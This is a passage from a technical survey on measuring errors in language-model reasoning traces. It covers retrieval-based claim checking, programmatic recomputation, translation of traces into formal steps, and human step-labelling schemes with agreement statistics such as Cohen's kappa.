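In one example, a reasoning model is asked when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. The model names David Zucker as the director, and the checker changes this to Melanie Mayron. In the next step, the model gives her date of birth as 21 July 1968, the checker changes it to 20 October 1952, and the final answer is right. A check at the end would have had to correct a trace based on the wrong person.

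The main tests used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, with Llama 3.3 70B as the checker. They covered four collections of questions that require combining several facts, plus 500 questions from SimpleQA. The scores rate the final answers:

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA (F1) | SimpleQA (F1) | Average over all five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without documents | 34.6 | 10.5 | 21.8 |
| One search before reasoning | 46.4 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
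| Search-o1, which searches during reasoning | 71.4 | 35.4 | 41.5 |
| CheckRLM | 73.4 | 40.0 | 45.4 |

F1 here measures word overlap between the answer and the reference answer, and the average also includes the share of exact matches. Neither number measures how often the checker was right about a claim. CheckRLM retrieves documents the model would not otherwise have had, and these can improve the answer even if the checker is poor at spotting errors. Xu and colleagues noticed that the checker sometimes added useful information while making a correction. The comparison with Search-o1 is fairer because that system also retrieves documents as it reasons, and CheckRLM's advantage over it is about four points.

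The results suggest that extraction matters. When Xu and colleagues trained a smaller checker to produce better claim lists and corrections, the claim-list training usually helped more. The checker's ability also matters. Replacing Llama with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B lowered the average from 45.4 to 37.8.

CheckRLM has other limits as a way of measuring errors. It checks only claims that help answer the question, so it may miss false claims made in passing. It leaves a paragraph unchanged when there are no relevant documents, which in effect treats the paragraph's claims as true, whereas Gekhman and colleagues would count them as false. Each correction also changes what the model writes next, so the number of corrections doesn't estimate how many errors the model would have made without them.

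### Traces that cite their evidence

When the source material is already in the prompt, the researcher can ask the model to cite a numbered passage for every step. The verifier can then compare each claim with the cited passage, which avoids errors from searching for evidence. In the earlier Buddy Rich example, if the trace cites the sentence about the drummer's birthplace to support the date of his first concert, the verifier can see that the sentence doesn't give that date.

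A verifier may still approve the claim because the date appeared in its training data. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that runs the verifier twice, first on the full prompt and then with the cited passages replaced by the word "REDACTED". The labels and layout stay the same, so the missing text should be the main difference. If the verifier's probability that the step is right hardly changes, its approval did not depend on the cited passages.

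They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the verifier gives probability p₁ with the passage and p₀ without it, the divergence is

p₁ ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)).

The verifier gives the step one probability with the passage and another, p₀, with the passage blanked. The step passes if the divergence between these two is at least as large as the divergence between a chosen target probability and p₀. Suppose the target is 0.90 and the verifier gives 0.95 with the passage. If blanking the passage lowers this to 0.10, the measured divergence is 1.99 and the required one is 1.76, so the step passes. If blanking lowers it only to 0.94, the measured divergence is about 0.001 and the required one is 0.012, so the step fails despite its probability of 0.95.

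The word "REDACTED" could make the verifier less confident, since it shows that evidence is missing. Karim and colleagues think this makes the test stricter, because a lower p₀ raises the required divergence. But a lower p₀ also raises the measured divergence. In the second case, a drop in p₀ to 0.10 caused by the marker alone would let the step pass. They suggest repeating the test with other ways of removing the passage, such as deleting it, and accepting a step only if it passes every time.

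Passing the test shows only that a step follows from its source, which may be wrong. Reasoning models also don't normally cite passages in their traces, so requiring citations may change the traces they produce. The test doesn't apply to facts recalled from memory, because there is no passage to cite.

### Where the checks go wrong

Taking a claim out of its context can turn a false statement into a true one. The Curie trace contains the false claim that Marie Curie shared the 1911 prize with Pierre. If the extractor leaves out the year and writes "Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize with Pierre Curie", the verifier will correctly approve the claim, because the two did share the 1903 prize. Extraction can also create an error. If the extractor drops "Suppose" from "Suppose the prize was in Physics", a supposition about the 1911 prize becomes a false claim.

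Gekhman and colleagues gave their extractor examples of fragments to leave out, such as "The year is 2001", and the checker can mark any that remain as "illegal". Neither safeguard catches a claim that the extractor has altered if it still makes sense. CheckRLM's extractor could also match a pronoun to the wrong person, since the name may be in an earlier paragraph that it isn't given. *To Call or Not to Call* keeps the original passage next to each claim, which at least lets someone compare the two.

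Claims that combine several statements cause a different problem. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give the example of a claim that thermodynamics provides the fundamental laws of energy conservation, mass conservation and chemical equilibrium. The document supports only the part about energy. A verifier that must answer yes or no will probably reject the whole claim, so one true statement and two unsupported ones are counted as a single error. The same claim would pass under the rule Atmakuru and Goyal used for their web checks, which counts a partly true claim as true. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend adding a "partial" label to test sets. Splitting the claim in three is better for measuring an error rate, because a "partial" verdict doesn't show how much of the claim failed.

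A search can also miss evidence that exists. Xu and colleagues reran the question about the film director, checking the trace only after the model had finished. The checker replaced the wrong director with Melanie Mayron, but the documents it retrieved did not include her date of birth, and the final answer stayed wrong. With the same documents, a checker using Gekhman and colleagues' rule would have called even her correct date of birth false, while one using CheckRLM's own rule would have left any date unchanged. A web search would probably find a film director's date of birth, but many true facts about villages, minor officials or old sports results appear on only a page or two.

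The evidence a verifier finds can be wrong. Suppose a newspaper misprints the opening year of a bridge as 1938 instead of 1936, and an online encyclopedia copies the error. A trace that gives 1936 now contradicts two sources, although one only repeats the other. When sources disagree, "unknown" is a reasonable verdict, but a checker with a single collection of documents may never see the disagreement. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that CheckRLM works with only one knowledge base and cannot resolve conflicts between several. Recording the source behind each verdict helps researchers recheck claims that rest on a single weak page.

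Other claims are true only at certain times. For the SimpleQA questions, CheckRLM searched KILT, a collection built from a 2019 copy of Wikipedia. A trace naming Charles III as the British monarch would be right today but would conflict with that copy. A live web search creates the opposite problem for older traces. A 2024 trace that correctly named Joe Biden as the US president could look wrong to a checker searching in 2026. The extractor can prevent much of this by adding the date the model wrote the trace, as in "In May 2024, Joe Biden was the US president". The evidence must then cover that date, and an old copy of Wikipedia often will not.

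### What verifiers have been tested on

Published scores for verifiers mostly come from tests that are simpler than checking a trace. Rao and Callison-Burch examined LLMAggreFact, a benchmark that combines nine claim-verification datasets from areas such as news, science and dialogue. Each example provides a claim, a document and a label for whether the document supports the claim, so the benchmark tests only the verdict, not the extraction of claims or the search for sources.

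The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, another small OpenAI model, explain its verdict on each of about 30,400 examples. They read 1,000 of these explanations and sorted them into six kinds of reasoning. In most cases, checking the claim meant finding a passage that stated or contradicted it almost directly. Combining information from several places was much less common overall, although one set of news summaries needed it about half the time. Checking a sequence of steps was very rare, accounting for at most about 0.9% of the cases in any dataset.

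These results probably make the benchmark look somewhat easier than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch kept only the 24,100 examples on which GPT-4o-mini agreed with the benchmark's label, and the 21% they dropped may well include many of the hardest. Their chart shows 27,988 cases of direct matching, more than the total number of explanations, so the counts can't be one per example. The general pattern still fits their other evidence. In one test, a document gave the boiling point of water as 212°F. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised verifier with 7 billion parameters, rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C. A much smaller model that reasoned before answering accepted the claim, although its reasoning first stated that 100°C equals 100°F.

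The smaller model was ClaimTrace, a 1-billion-parameter verifier that Rao and Callison-Burch trained on the explanations. They used it to see which mistakes are common in different subjects. On general claims, its most common mistake was approving a claim because the wording resembled the document, which happened in 5.3% of all examples. On scientific claims, 41.4% of its mistakes came from excessive caution, such as rejecting a true claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. Another 32.8% involved negation or time. A larger verifier might make different mistakes, but these show that a verifier's accuracy on news summaries can't be assumed to hold for traces about biology.

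Checking the claims in a trace often requires kinds of reasoning that the benchmark rarely tests. To confirm that Curie was 44 at the 1911 ceremony, a verifier has to find her date of birth and the date of the ceremony in separate places, then calculate her age. On claims adapted from school mathematics problems, both ClaimTrace and a specialised 7-billion-parameter verifier did little better than chance. ClaimTrace rejected the true claim that a woman named Janet makes $18 a day at the farmers' market, even though the document contained all the numbers needed to calculate this.

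## Checking calculations and deductions with programs

A verifier that only reads may reject Janet's $18 a day even when it has all the numbers, but a program can calculate the amount. Calculations can be tested more strongly than facts about the world because their results don't depend on a source. A program will always compute 1911 − 1867 as 44, but evidence about Marie Curie's letter may be missing, outdated or wrong. Nwadike and colleagues suggest similar checks for other material, such as replaying an agent's tool calls to see whether the results match the trace. The main difficulty is translating the text into something a program can run.

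### Recomputing the equations in the text

The simplest method searches the trace for equations such as "9 × 5 = 50", evaluates the left side and compares the result with the right. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) uses this method to filter a model's solutions before training the model on them. It finds additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions with a text pattern and recalculates them with SymPy, an open-source algebra library. The check takes little compute, and because the pattern copies the numbers directly, it can't accidentally correct an error.

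A solution passes Zhang's arithmetic check if at least 80% of its equations are right or if the pattern finds no equations in it. Among 46,836 correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems, 84.1% passed. This includes the 21.7% in which the pattern found no equations, so no arithmetic was checked. Leaving those out raises the failure rate from 15.9% to about 20%.

False alarms are possible, although Zhang argues that gaps in the pattern cause missed errors instead. The two sides of an equation have to agree to within a millionth, so "10 ÷ 3 = 3.33" fails even though the rounding is reasonable. A pattern that expects two numbers might also match only the "3 × 4 = 14" in "2 + 3 × 4 = 14", so a correct equation would be marked wrong.

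Even a perfect pattern would miss some errors. Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 6 candles and sells 30 candles. Recomputing the equations would miss all of these:

- a right sum on the wrong numbers: "16 × 6 = 96 candles";
- a wrong formula: "17 + 6 = 23 candles";
- a quantity never written as an equation: "After the sale, 82 candles are left", when the true number is 72.

Zhang adds two rough checks for such cases. One flags a named quantity whose value changes by more than half between distant steps, and the other flags impossible values such as a negative number of people. Neither would catch the 23 candles, since 23 is a plausible number and doesn't contradict anything earlier in the trace.

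*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much recomputation can miss. It uses iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems with a record of which quantities each result depends on. Each solution gives every quantity a letter and calculates it from earlier ones modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23). A program checks that the trace defines each letter before using it, calculates each result from exactly the recorded quantities, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the requested quantity.

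In one problem, the number of organs in a manatee is the number of salivary glands (Q) plus the number of ilea, which are parts of the intestine (w). Suppose a trace contains A + w instead of Q + w, where A is the number of manatees in a salt marsh. A and Q are both 21, so the total is right and recomputing it doesn't reveal the error. The iGSM checker rejects the step because it uses A where it should use Q.

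Puduppully and colleagues trained small models (124 million parameters) only on valid traces and then gave them harder problems. On the hardest ones, more than half of the invalid traces with right answers passed every syntax and arithmetic check and failed only because they used the wrong quantities, so recomputing the arithmetic would have missed them. The models wrote in a fixed format, and the share could be quite different for a reasoning model writing ordinary prose. The checker ignores which operation combines the quantities, so a trace can pass and still give a wrong answer.

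### Errors carried forward

Suppose the candle shop also receives 12 more candles after the sale and divides its stock equally among four shelves. A trace might get the first product wrong and do everything else correctly:

| Step in the trace | Calculation | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 106 candles | Wrong | 102 |
| 106 − 30 = 76 after the sale | Right | 72 |
| 76 + 12 = 88 after the delivery | Right | 84 |
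| 88 ÷ 4 = 22 on each shelf | Right | 21 |

The model miscalculated once, but all four statements about the candles are false. The error count is therefore one if each step is judged against its own premises and four if it is judged against the truth. It depends on whether the extracted claim is "106 − 30 = 76" or "76 candles are left".

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) introduces the term "accumulation error" for steps like the last three, which are correct in isolation but start from a false premise. It has a model identify the premises of each step and then checks the step against those premises alone. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) counts a logical step as correct if it follows from the previous steps, so the last three would count as correct.

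*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the choice by discarding every step after the first wrong one. In its example, a model simplifying a logical expression drops a pair of brackets, then evaluates the altered expression correctly. Cutting the trace at the first error gives clean examples for training or testing a detector, but it can't give an error rate per step. The candle trace would be reduced to a single wrong step, and any later, unrelated mistake would not be counted.

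Judging against premises doesn't always give a lower error count than judging against the truth. If the model had written "106 − 30 = 72", it would have made a second miscalculation that cancelled the first and restored the true value. If the remaining steps were right, there would be two errors against the premises and only one against the truth.

Judging each step against its premises is better for measuring how often a model miscalculates, but someone who copies a stock figure from the middle of the trace needs to know whether the figure is true. Labelling carried-forward errors separately serves both purposes. The original candle trace then has one new error and three carried-forward errors.

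### Translating a trace into typed steps

Equations are only part of most traces. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, describe a system that also covers the reasoning between them, using a language model to translate the whole trace into a small formal language. The model first reads the problem without the trace and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. In a separate call, it reads the problem, the list and the trace, and translates the trace into four types of step:

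- **ASSUME** introduces a premise. A language model checks whether it is consistent with the listed context.
- **COMPUTE** gives a formula and the value claimed for it. A program evaluates the formula using the values from the previous step and compares the results.
- **DEDUCE** draws a conclusion from named premises using a stated rule, such as "if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true". A language model judges only whether the conclusion follows. If none of the stricter rules fits, the step can use a general "direct deduction" rule.
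- **CONCLUDE** gives the final answer. A language model takes the earlier claims as true and judges whether the answer follows from them.

A program also checks that each step relies only on earlier ones. At every step, it tests the constraints that can be written as formulas, such as a rule that a robot must never enter a certain square. A language model judges the other constraints, and the trace fails if any check fails.

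As an invented example, suppose the question is whether a shop with 17 boxes of 6 candles can fill an order for 105. The trace has three steps, followed by the final answer "Yes":

| Text | Translation | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "There are 17 boxes of 6 candles." | ASSUME: boxes = 17, per_box = 6 | Passes, because it matches the problem |
| "17 × 6 = 106." | COMPUTE: candles = boxes × per_box, claimed value 106 | Fails, because the program gets 102 |
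| "106 is more than 105, so there are enough." | DEDUCE: there are enough candles, from candles = 106 | Passes, because it follows from 106 |
| "Yes." | CONCLUDE: the shop can fill the order | Passes, because it follows from the earlier claims |

The last two steps are false, but they pass because VeryTrace checks whether they follow from their premises. Checking steps this way identifies the one where the model went wrong.

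VeryTrace is much weaker on facts about the world. It compares assumptions with the problem's context, but its translation prompt has the model add the trace's own assumptions to that context. If a trace gave Curie's birth year as 1866 and the question didn't mention the year, the assumption could pass. The calculation "1911 − 1866 = 45" would also pass, since the arithmetic is correct. Factual claims like the birth year still need checking against sources.

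When a check fails, VeryTrace sends the model a description of the error and asks for a new trace, up to five times. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, 300 robot-planning tasks from LLM-BabyBench, and questions about family relationships from CLUTRR. The fairest comparison uses Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking throughout, so that VeryTrace doesn't benefit from a stronger model. The table gives the share of final answers or plans that were right:

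| Method | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to check its own draft | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

VeryTrace's gain in robot planning is much more convincing than its improvement on AIME, which is only two problems out of 30. On CLUTRR, which tests reasoning about family relationships, VeryTrace did no better than Chain-of-Verification, probably because the questions contain little to calculate. A program handled about 81% of the calculation checks on AIME but less than 3% on CLUTRR.

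Zhong and colleagues also replaced the program's checks with a language model's judgement. Accuracy on AIME fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, again a difference of only two problems. In robot planning, accuracy fell from 82% to 77% on the largest tasks but rose from 98% to 99% on the smallest, which suggests that the program helps most with long plans.

These results measure final answers after repair. To test error detection directly, Zhong and colleagues ran VeryTrace on the grade-school part of *ProcessBench*. It accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones (sensitivity about 90%, specificity about 89%). At these rates, if 35 of 1,000 solutions were faulty, VeryTrace would reject about 32 of them, along with about 110 correct solutions. Its rejections would therefore need a second check before anyone could treat them as errors.

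The traces in the main tests were also unusually tidy. The AIME prompt, for example, included instructions to number the steps, list each step's premises and make the steps as small as possible. A raw reasoning trace with restarts and retracted statements would probably be harder to translate.

### Exact checks in grid puzzles

In some puzzles, a program can compare the trace's claims with the full solution. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, built a test of 21 kinds of grid puzzle and analysed the traces in detail for one of them, Tents. The player must place a tent beside each tree, without letting tents touch, so that every row and column has the required number. A claim such as "There is a tent in row 2, column 3" is either true or false in the solution, so a program can check it without searching for evidence.

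Extraction combines text patterns with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The patterns find likely claims, and the model fills in missing details. The model also extracts claims from the text independently. After merging the two lists, it removes any claim that the text doesn't support. The extractor records each claim's source sentence and marks suppositions as tentative. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then links each claim to the earlier claims it depends on.

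A program checks claims about tent positions against the puzzle's solution, and claims about the rules or clues against the starting grid. If the model supposes that a square has a tent and then finds a contradiction, the supposition doesn't count as an error.

Some claims depend on what the model has already placed. "Row 3 needs one more tent" may be true at one point and false two sentences later. A program could check this exactly given every placement the model had accepted so far, but reconstructing those placements from the text is unreliable. Berdoz and colleagues left such claims unverified, which on average made up less than 15% of the claims for every model and grid size.

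The researchers compared 35 traces that solved a Tents puzzle with 10 that failed on puzzles of similar size, all from three open models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2). On average, 90% of the checked claims were true in the solved traces and 78% in the failed ones. The first false claim appeared about half as far into the chain of deductions in failed traces as in solved ones. These figures cover one type of puzzle and only ten failures, so they are weak evidence of how often reasoning models make false claims elsewhere.

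In a larger set of 85 solved puzzles, traces had a higher share of true claims when more of their claims contributed to the solution, with a correlation of 0.58. This is consistent with many false claims occurring in steps the answer doesn't depend on. Placement claims are judged against the truth, so one misplaced tent can also make several later claims that build on it false.

The truth check is exact, but the list of claims can vary each time it is extracted. When Berdoz and colleagues extracted claims from the same trace three times, the average overlap between runs ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the model that wrote the trace. Overlap is the number of claims found in both runs divided by the number found in either. If two runs each find 25 claims and share 22, the overlap is 22 out of 28, or 0.79. High overlap shows that the extractor is consistent, though it could still make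 the same mistake every time.

The links between claims are less reliable. The researchers checked 200 of the inferences by hand and found 151, or 75.5%, fully correct. Most of the others lacked a premise. Faulty links matter more for separating new errors from carried-forward ones than for counting false placements. The separation requires knowing which earlier claim led to each later one, while the program checks placements without using the links.

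### Errors in translation

Like a claim extractor, a translator can silently correct the text. It might turn "17 × 6 = 106" into "17 × 6 = 102", and the program would accept the step. It could also introduce an error by miscopying a correct calculation. Silent corrections are the greater danger when measuring error rates, because they leave nothing for the checker to flag.

VeryTrace reads the problem separately from the trace because a translator that has already read a faulty trace might leave out the constraint the trace breaks. Zhong and colleagues compared their method with a version that extracts the context and translates the trace in one call. Separate calls gave better final answers on AIME (90.0% against 86.7%) and on a set of small robot-planning tasks (94.7% against 88.4%), but slightly worse ones on family relationships (69.3% against 70.7%). The AIME difference is a single problem,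 and none of these figures measures how many errors the translator repaired.

Zhong and colleagues also had a language model rate how faithfully VeryTrace translated traces from 400 large robot-planning tasks. The average rating was 7.72 out of 10 when VeryTrace reached the right verdict and 7.55 when it reached the wrong one. They take this as evidence that translation quality affects verification, but the difference is small compared with the spread of the ratings. A translation can also score 7 or 8 despite minor omissions and additions, and changing one digit could be enough to hide an error.

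*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. Experts judged that the translation did not match what the student meant in 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). The overall rate of 3.5% hides the much higher rate on incorrect steps, which are the ones a checker most needs to catch.

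In 12 cases, the student made a small error, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns). The translator tended to repair these errors despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. If it repaired all 12, even a perfect proof checker could catch at most 105 of the 117 incorrect steps, or about 90%. Other unfaithful translations turned vague statements into stronger claims than the student intended. Traces from reasoning models may contain different kinds of mistakes, but a translator could repair those too.

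*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports a similar check on a model's reasoning about computer programs. A second model translated each step into a logical implication, and a manual review found 90 of 108 translations correct, or 83.3%. According to the paper, a bad translation can flag a correct step or validate a flawed one. The 83.3% figure doesn't show which happened more often, so it can't be used to correct an error rate.

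Researchers should therefore measure translation accuracy separately for correct and faulty steps. A program can also check that every number in the translation appears in the original sentence. This would catch a translator that changed 106 to 102, but not one that added a missing transpose. For plain arithmetic, it's safer to copy the equation directly and use a language model only for the steps that the text pattern can't match.

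## Labelling steps by hand

A person usually has to decide whether a translation kept the meaning of a step, or whether a source supports a claim. Researchers use these human labels mainly as the reference for scoring automatic checkers, so errors in the labels carry over into every sensitivity and specificity calculated from them. Researchers can also estimate an error rate directly from a small labelled sample. If an expert labels 200 random steps, each from a different trace, and finds 24 faulty, the estimated error rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 17%. A labelled sample can also be used to correct the rate that an automatic checker gives.

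### Designing the task

PRM800K was the first large set of step labels in mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for competition problems. They collected the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, but their instructions cover most of the choices involved in any labelling task.

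Annotators need a trace divided into steps before they can label it. Lightman and colleagues trained GPT-4 to put each step on its own line, but ordinary reasoning traces have no such markers. Researchers often split them at sentences or blank lines, and Lee and Hockenmaier warn that the resulting steps vary in size with the format a model learned in training. A difference between two models' error rates per step can therefore partly reflect how they format their text.

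The labels also need exact definitions. In PRM800K, a step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. A true statement can get a negative label because it is an unreasonable next step, so the number of negative labels is not a count of factual errors.

Annotators can mark every error or stop at the first. In PRM800K they stopped at the first negative step, partly to keep the work short. Marking every error requires a rule for steps that build on earlier mistakes. In the guidelines for *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of models' reasoning on familiar puzzles, a step is a "cascading error" only if its premise comes directly from an earlier faulty conclusion. Under the same guidelines, annotators mark an error when they are uncertain, which raises the error count.

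Another choice is whether to show annotators the right answer. Lightman and colleagues showed them the final answer, which can help them notice their own misunderstandings, but not a worked solution, which might bias them towards one method. Annotators who know that a trace reached the right answer may read its steps less critically.

Telling labellers how often a model is right can change their labels. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), clinicians judged GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions chosen because the model did badly on them. After 149 of the 319 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model was right only 20% of the time. The one clinician who judged every question then agreed with the model less often (57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%) and with the official answers more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). Agreement rates barely changed among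 the other clinicians, who divided the same questions between them.

Labels also depend on the evidence annotators use. Giving every annotator the same passages makes the labels easier to reproduce, but a claim the passages don't support may still be true. Letting annotators search freely makes the labels more accurate, although two people may find different sources.

If only one person labels each step, researchers can't measure disagreement between annotators. When several people do, researchers can resolve disagreements by majority vote, ask another expert to decide, or drop the item. They can also test the annotators. Lightman and colleagues admitted only people who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. They later mixed more test questions into the work and removed annotators whose quality had dropped too far.

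PRM800K can't show how often GPT-4 made mistakes, because the researchers mostly selected solutions that had a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer. The researchers also discarded steps that annotators couldn't finish labelling, which may have removed some of the hardest ones.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. However, two people who call nearly every step correct will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

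κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The correction matters most when errors are rare. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), a sample of 1,152 steps from PRM800K's test problems had errors in 11.2%. Suppose two annotators label 200 steps with about that share of errors:

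| | B says faulty | B says correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says faulty | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| A says correct | 10 | 168 | 178 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

The two annotators agree on 180 of the 200 steps, or 90%. Each calls 11% of the steps faulty, so by chance they would both say "faulty" on 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.2% and both say "correct" on 0.89 × 0.89 = 79.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 80.4%, and κ is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49. Most of their agreement is on steps they both called correct. Of the 32 steps that at least one of them called faulty, they agree on only 12. If each had called half the steps faulty, the same 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80.

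This makes raw agreement hard to interpret. The three annotators in *PHANTOM RECALL* agreed 89% to 93% of the time, which could be excellent or mediocre depending on how common errors were. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) report both raw agreement (91%) and κ (0.82) for *Annotrace*, a tool for labelling the traces of AI agents. Their annotators were two language models, though. Two annotators, whether models or people, can make the same mistake, so even a high κ doesn't prove that the labels are correct.

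Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the same idea to more than two annotators.

### REVEAL: labelling facts and logic separately

REVEAL, a dataset introduced in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), is a good template for labelling factual reasoning because it separates judgments that other schemes combine. Its main part has 1,002 answers to 704 questions, split into 3,360 sentences. The questions require general knowledge, sports knowledge, facts from two Wikipedia passages, or a numerical estimate. GPT-3, Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2 wrote the answers.

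Annotators answered up to four questions about each step:

1. Is it relevant to the question?
2. Does it bring in outside knowledge, draw an inference from earlier steps, or both?
3. If it brings in knowledge, does a Wikipedia paragraph support it fully, support it partly, contradict it or leave it unsupported?
4. If it draws an inference, does the inference follow from the question and the earlier steps?

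The researchers made the third question, on logic, a separate task, often done by different people, because checking a sentence against a source and following an argument take different kinds of attention. For this task, annotators assumed that all the stated facts were true. One example states that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows, so the error counts only as factual. Steps after a faulty inference have no logic label.

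For the factual task, annotators read up to three paragraphs and stopped when one fully supported or contradicted the step. Each item normally received five labels from a pool of 13 annotators, who gave a written reason for every label. Agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for factual support and 0.46 for logic.

The researchers set aside any answer with a step on which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed. They published these answers, 18% of the total, separately as REVEAL-Open. Annotators disagreed about factual support most often because they were unsure how much general knowledge to assume (26% of the disputed steps) or what the labels meant (24%). In the logic task, 42% of the disputed steps involved a calculation or a unit. Recomputing the result with a program could prevent many of those disagreements.

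Among the answers the researchers kept, 77.3% had at least one step without full factual support, and 18.5% had a faulty inference. They concluded that the models writing the answers were worse at factual support than at logic. The true gap is probably smaller. Annotators found 38.6% of the factual steps unsupported, but when the researchers re-examined 40 of these, only 19 were false. The other 21 were true, but the retrieved paragraphs were irrelevant or not enough on their own to support them. At that rate, about 18% of factual steps were both unsupported and false, while 12.5% of logical steps were wrong.

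The automatic verifiers had the opposite weakness. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising good steps and bad ones:

| Verifier | Factual support | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained to judge whether one text supports another | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 |

T5 was best at judging support and worst at judging logic, so Lee and Hockenmaier caution against using one verifier for both. The prompted models tended to approve faulty inferences. They did better when they judged an answer step by step. PaLM 2 scored 61.9 when it gave one verdict on the whole answer and 76.4 when the researchers combined its verdicts on each step.

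These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the verifiers are several generations old and the answers averaged 3.4 sentences, far shorter than the traces of today's reasoning models. Later models check reasoning much better, as the 2025 results below show. But those results come from different questions, so we can't tell from them whether logic is still harder to verify than factual support.

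### FindTheFlaws: expert labels in specialist fields

REVEAL's questions mostly need general knowledge, but finding a mistake in a surgical or legal argument takes an expert. Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets for such cases, one of which covers law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language:

| Material | Annotators | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 319 medical exam questions | Two clinicians per question | 0.51 |
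| 2,383 sentences about surgery | A surgical resident and a general practitioner | 0.58 |
| 522 sentences about US law | Three licensed attorneys per sentence | 0.52 |
| 1,938 sentences about Lojban | Two experienced users of the language | 0.66 |
| 648 programming problems | Two programmers per problem | 0.93 |
| 191 advanced science questions | Specialists, most with a PhD | Not reported |
| 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance | The researchers | Not reported |

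Agreement was highest on whether a program worked, a judgement the programmers had to support with test cases. When they disagreed with each other or with the original label, a university lecturer in computer science decided. The clinicians chose the same answer only 60.8% of the time, although they spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. In law, surgery and Lojban, the researchers left disputed sentences out of the model tests.

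The models had two tasks: to say whether a solution or sentence was flawed, and to name the flaw. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy on the first task and the second is the share of flawed items for which the explanation matched an expert's:

| Material | Other experts | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 91% / 85% | 91% / 82% | 87% / 82% |
| Law | 90% / 59% | 72% / 46% | 89% / 82% |
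| Lojban | 92% / 87% | 81% / 72% | 84% / 62% |
| Medical exam questions | 58% / 34% | 84% / 66% | 83% / 54% |

OpenAI's o3-mini also classified 88% of the mathematics, science and finance solutions and 97% of the programs correctly. Both models dated from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. A Claude model judged whether the explanations matched the reference, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that it might favour certain styles. That could have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, especially in law, where its explanations matched the reference more often than another expert's did.

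In a harder version of the programming task, the one most relevant to reasoning traces, models read explanations that reached the right verdict on a program but contained an error. The best model, o3-mini, named the same error as the reference annotator in only 23.6% of cases, and a second human annotator did so in 26.4%. Usually only one of the two annotators had noticed any flaw. Experts can therefore miss errors in reasoning that reaches the right conclusion, and a single expert's labels may seriously undercount them.

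The datasets don't show how often errors occur naturally. The researchers had GPT-4 insert errors into some solutions and asked specialists to make many of the science errors harder to spot. In law, surgery and Lojban, models wrote arguments for both the right and the wrong answer.

### When traces run to thousands of words

Labelling becomes very expensive as traces get longer. Each REVEAL annotation took five to ten minutes, so five labels for every step of a 100-step trace would take 42 to 83 hours. Researchers have looked for cheaper labels since PRM800K. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes methods that sample continuations from a step and check their final answers. These methods need no human labelling, but they measure only the step's utility.

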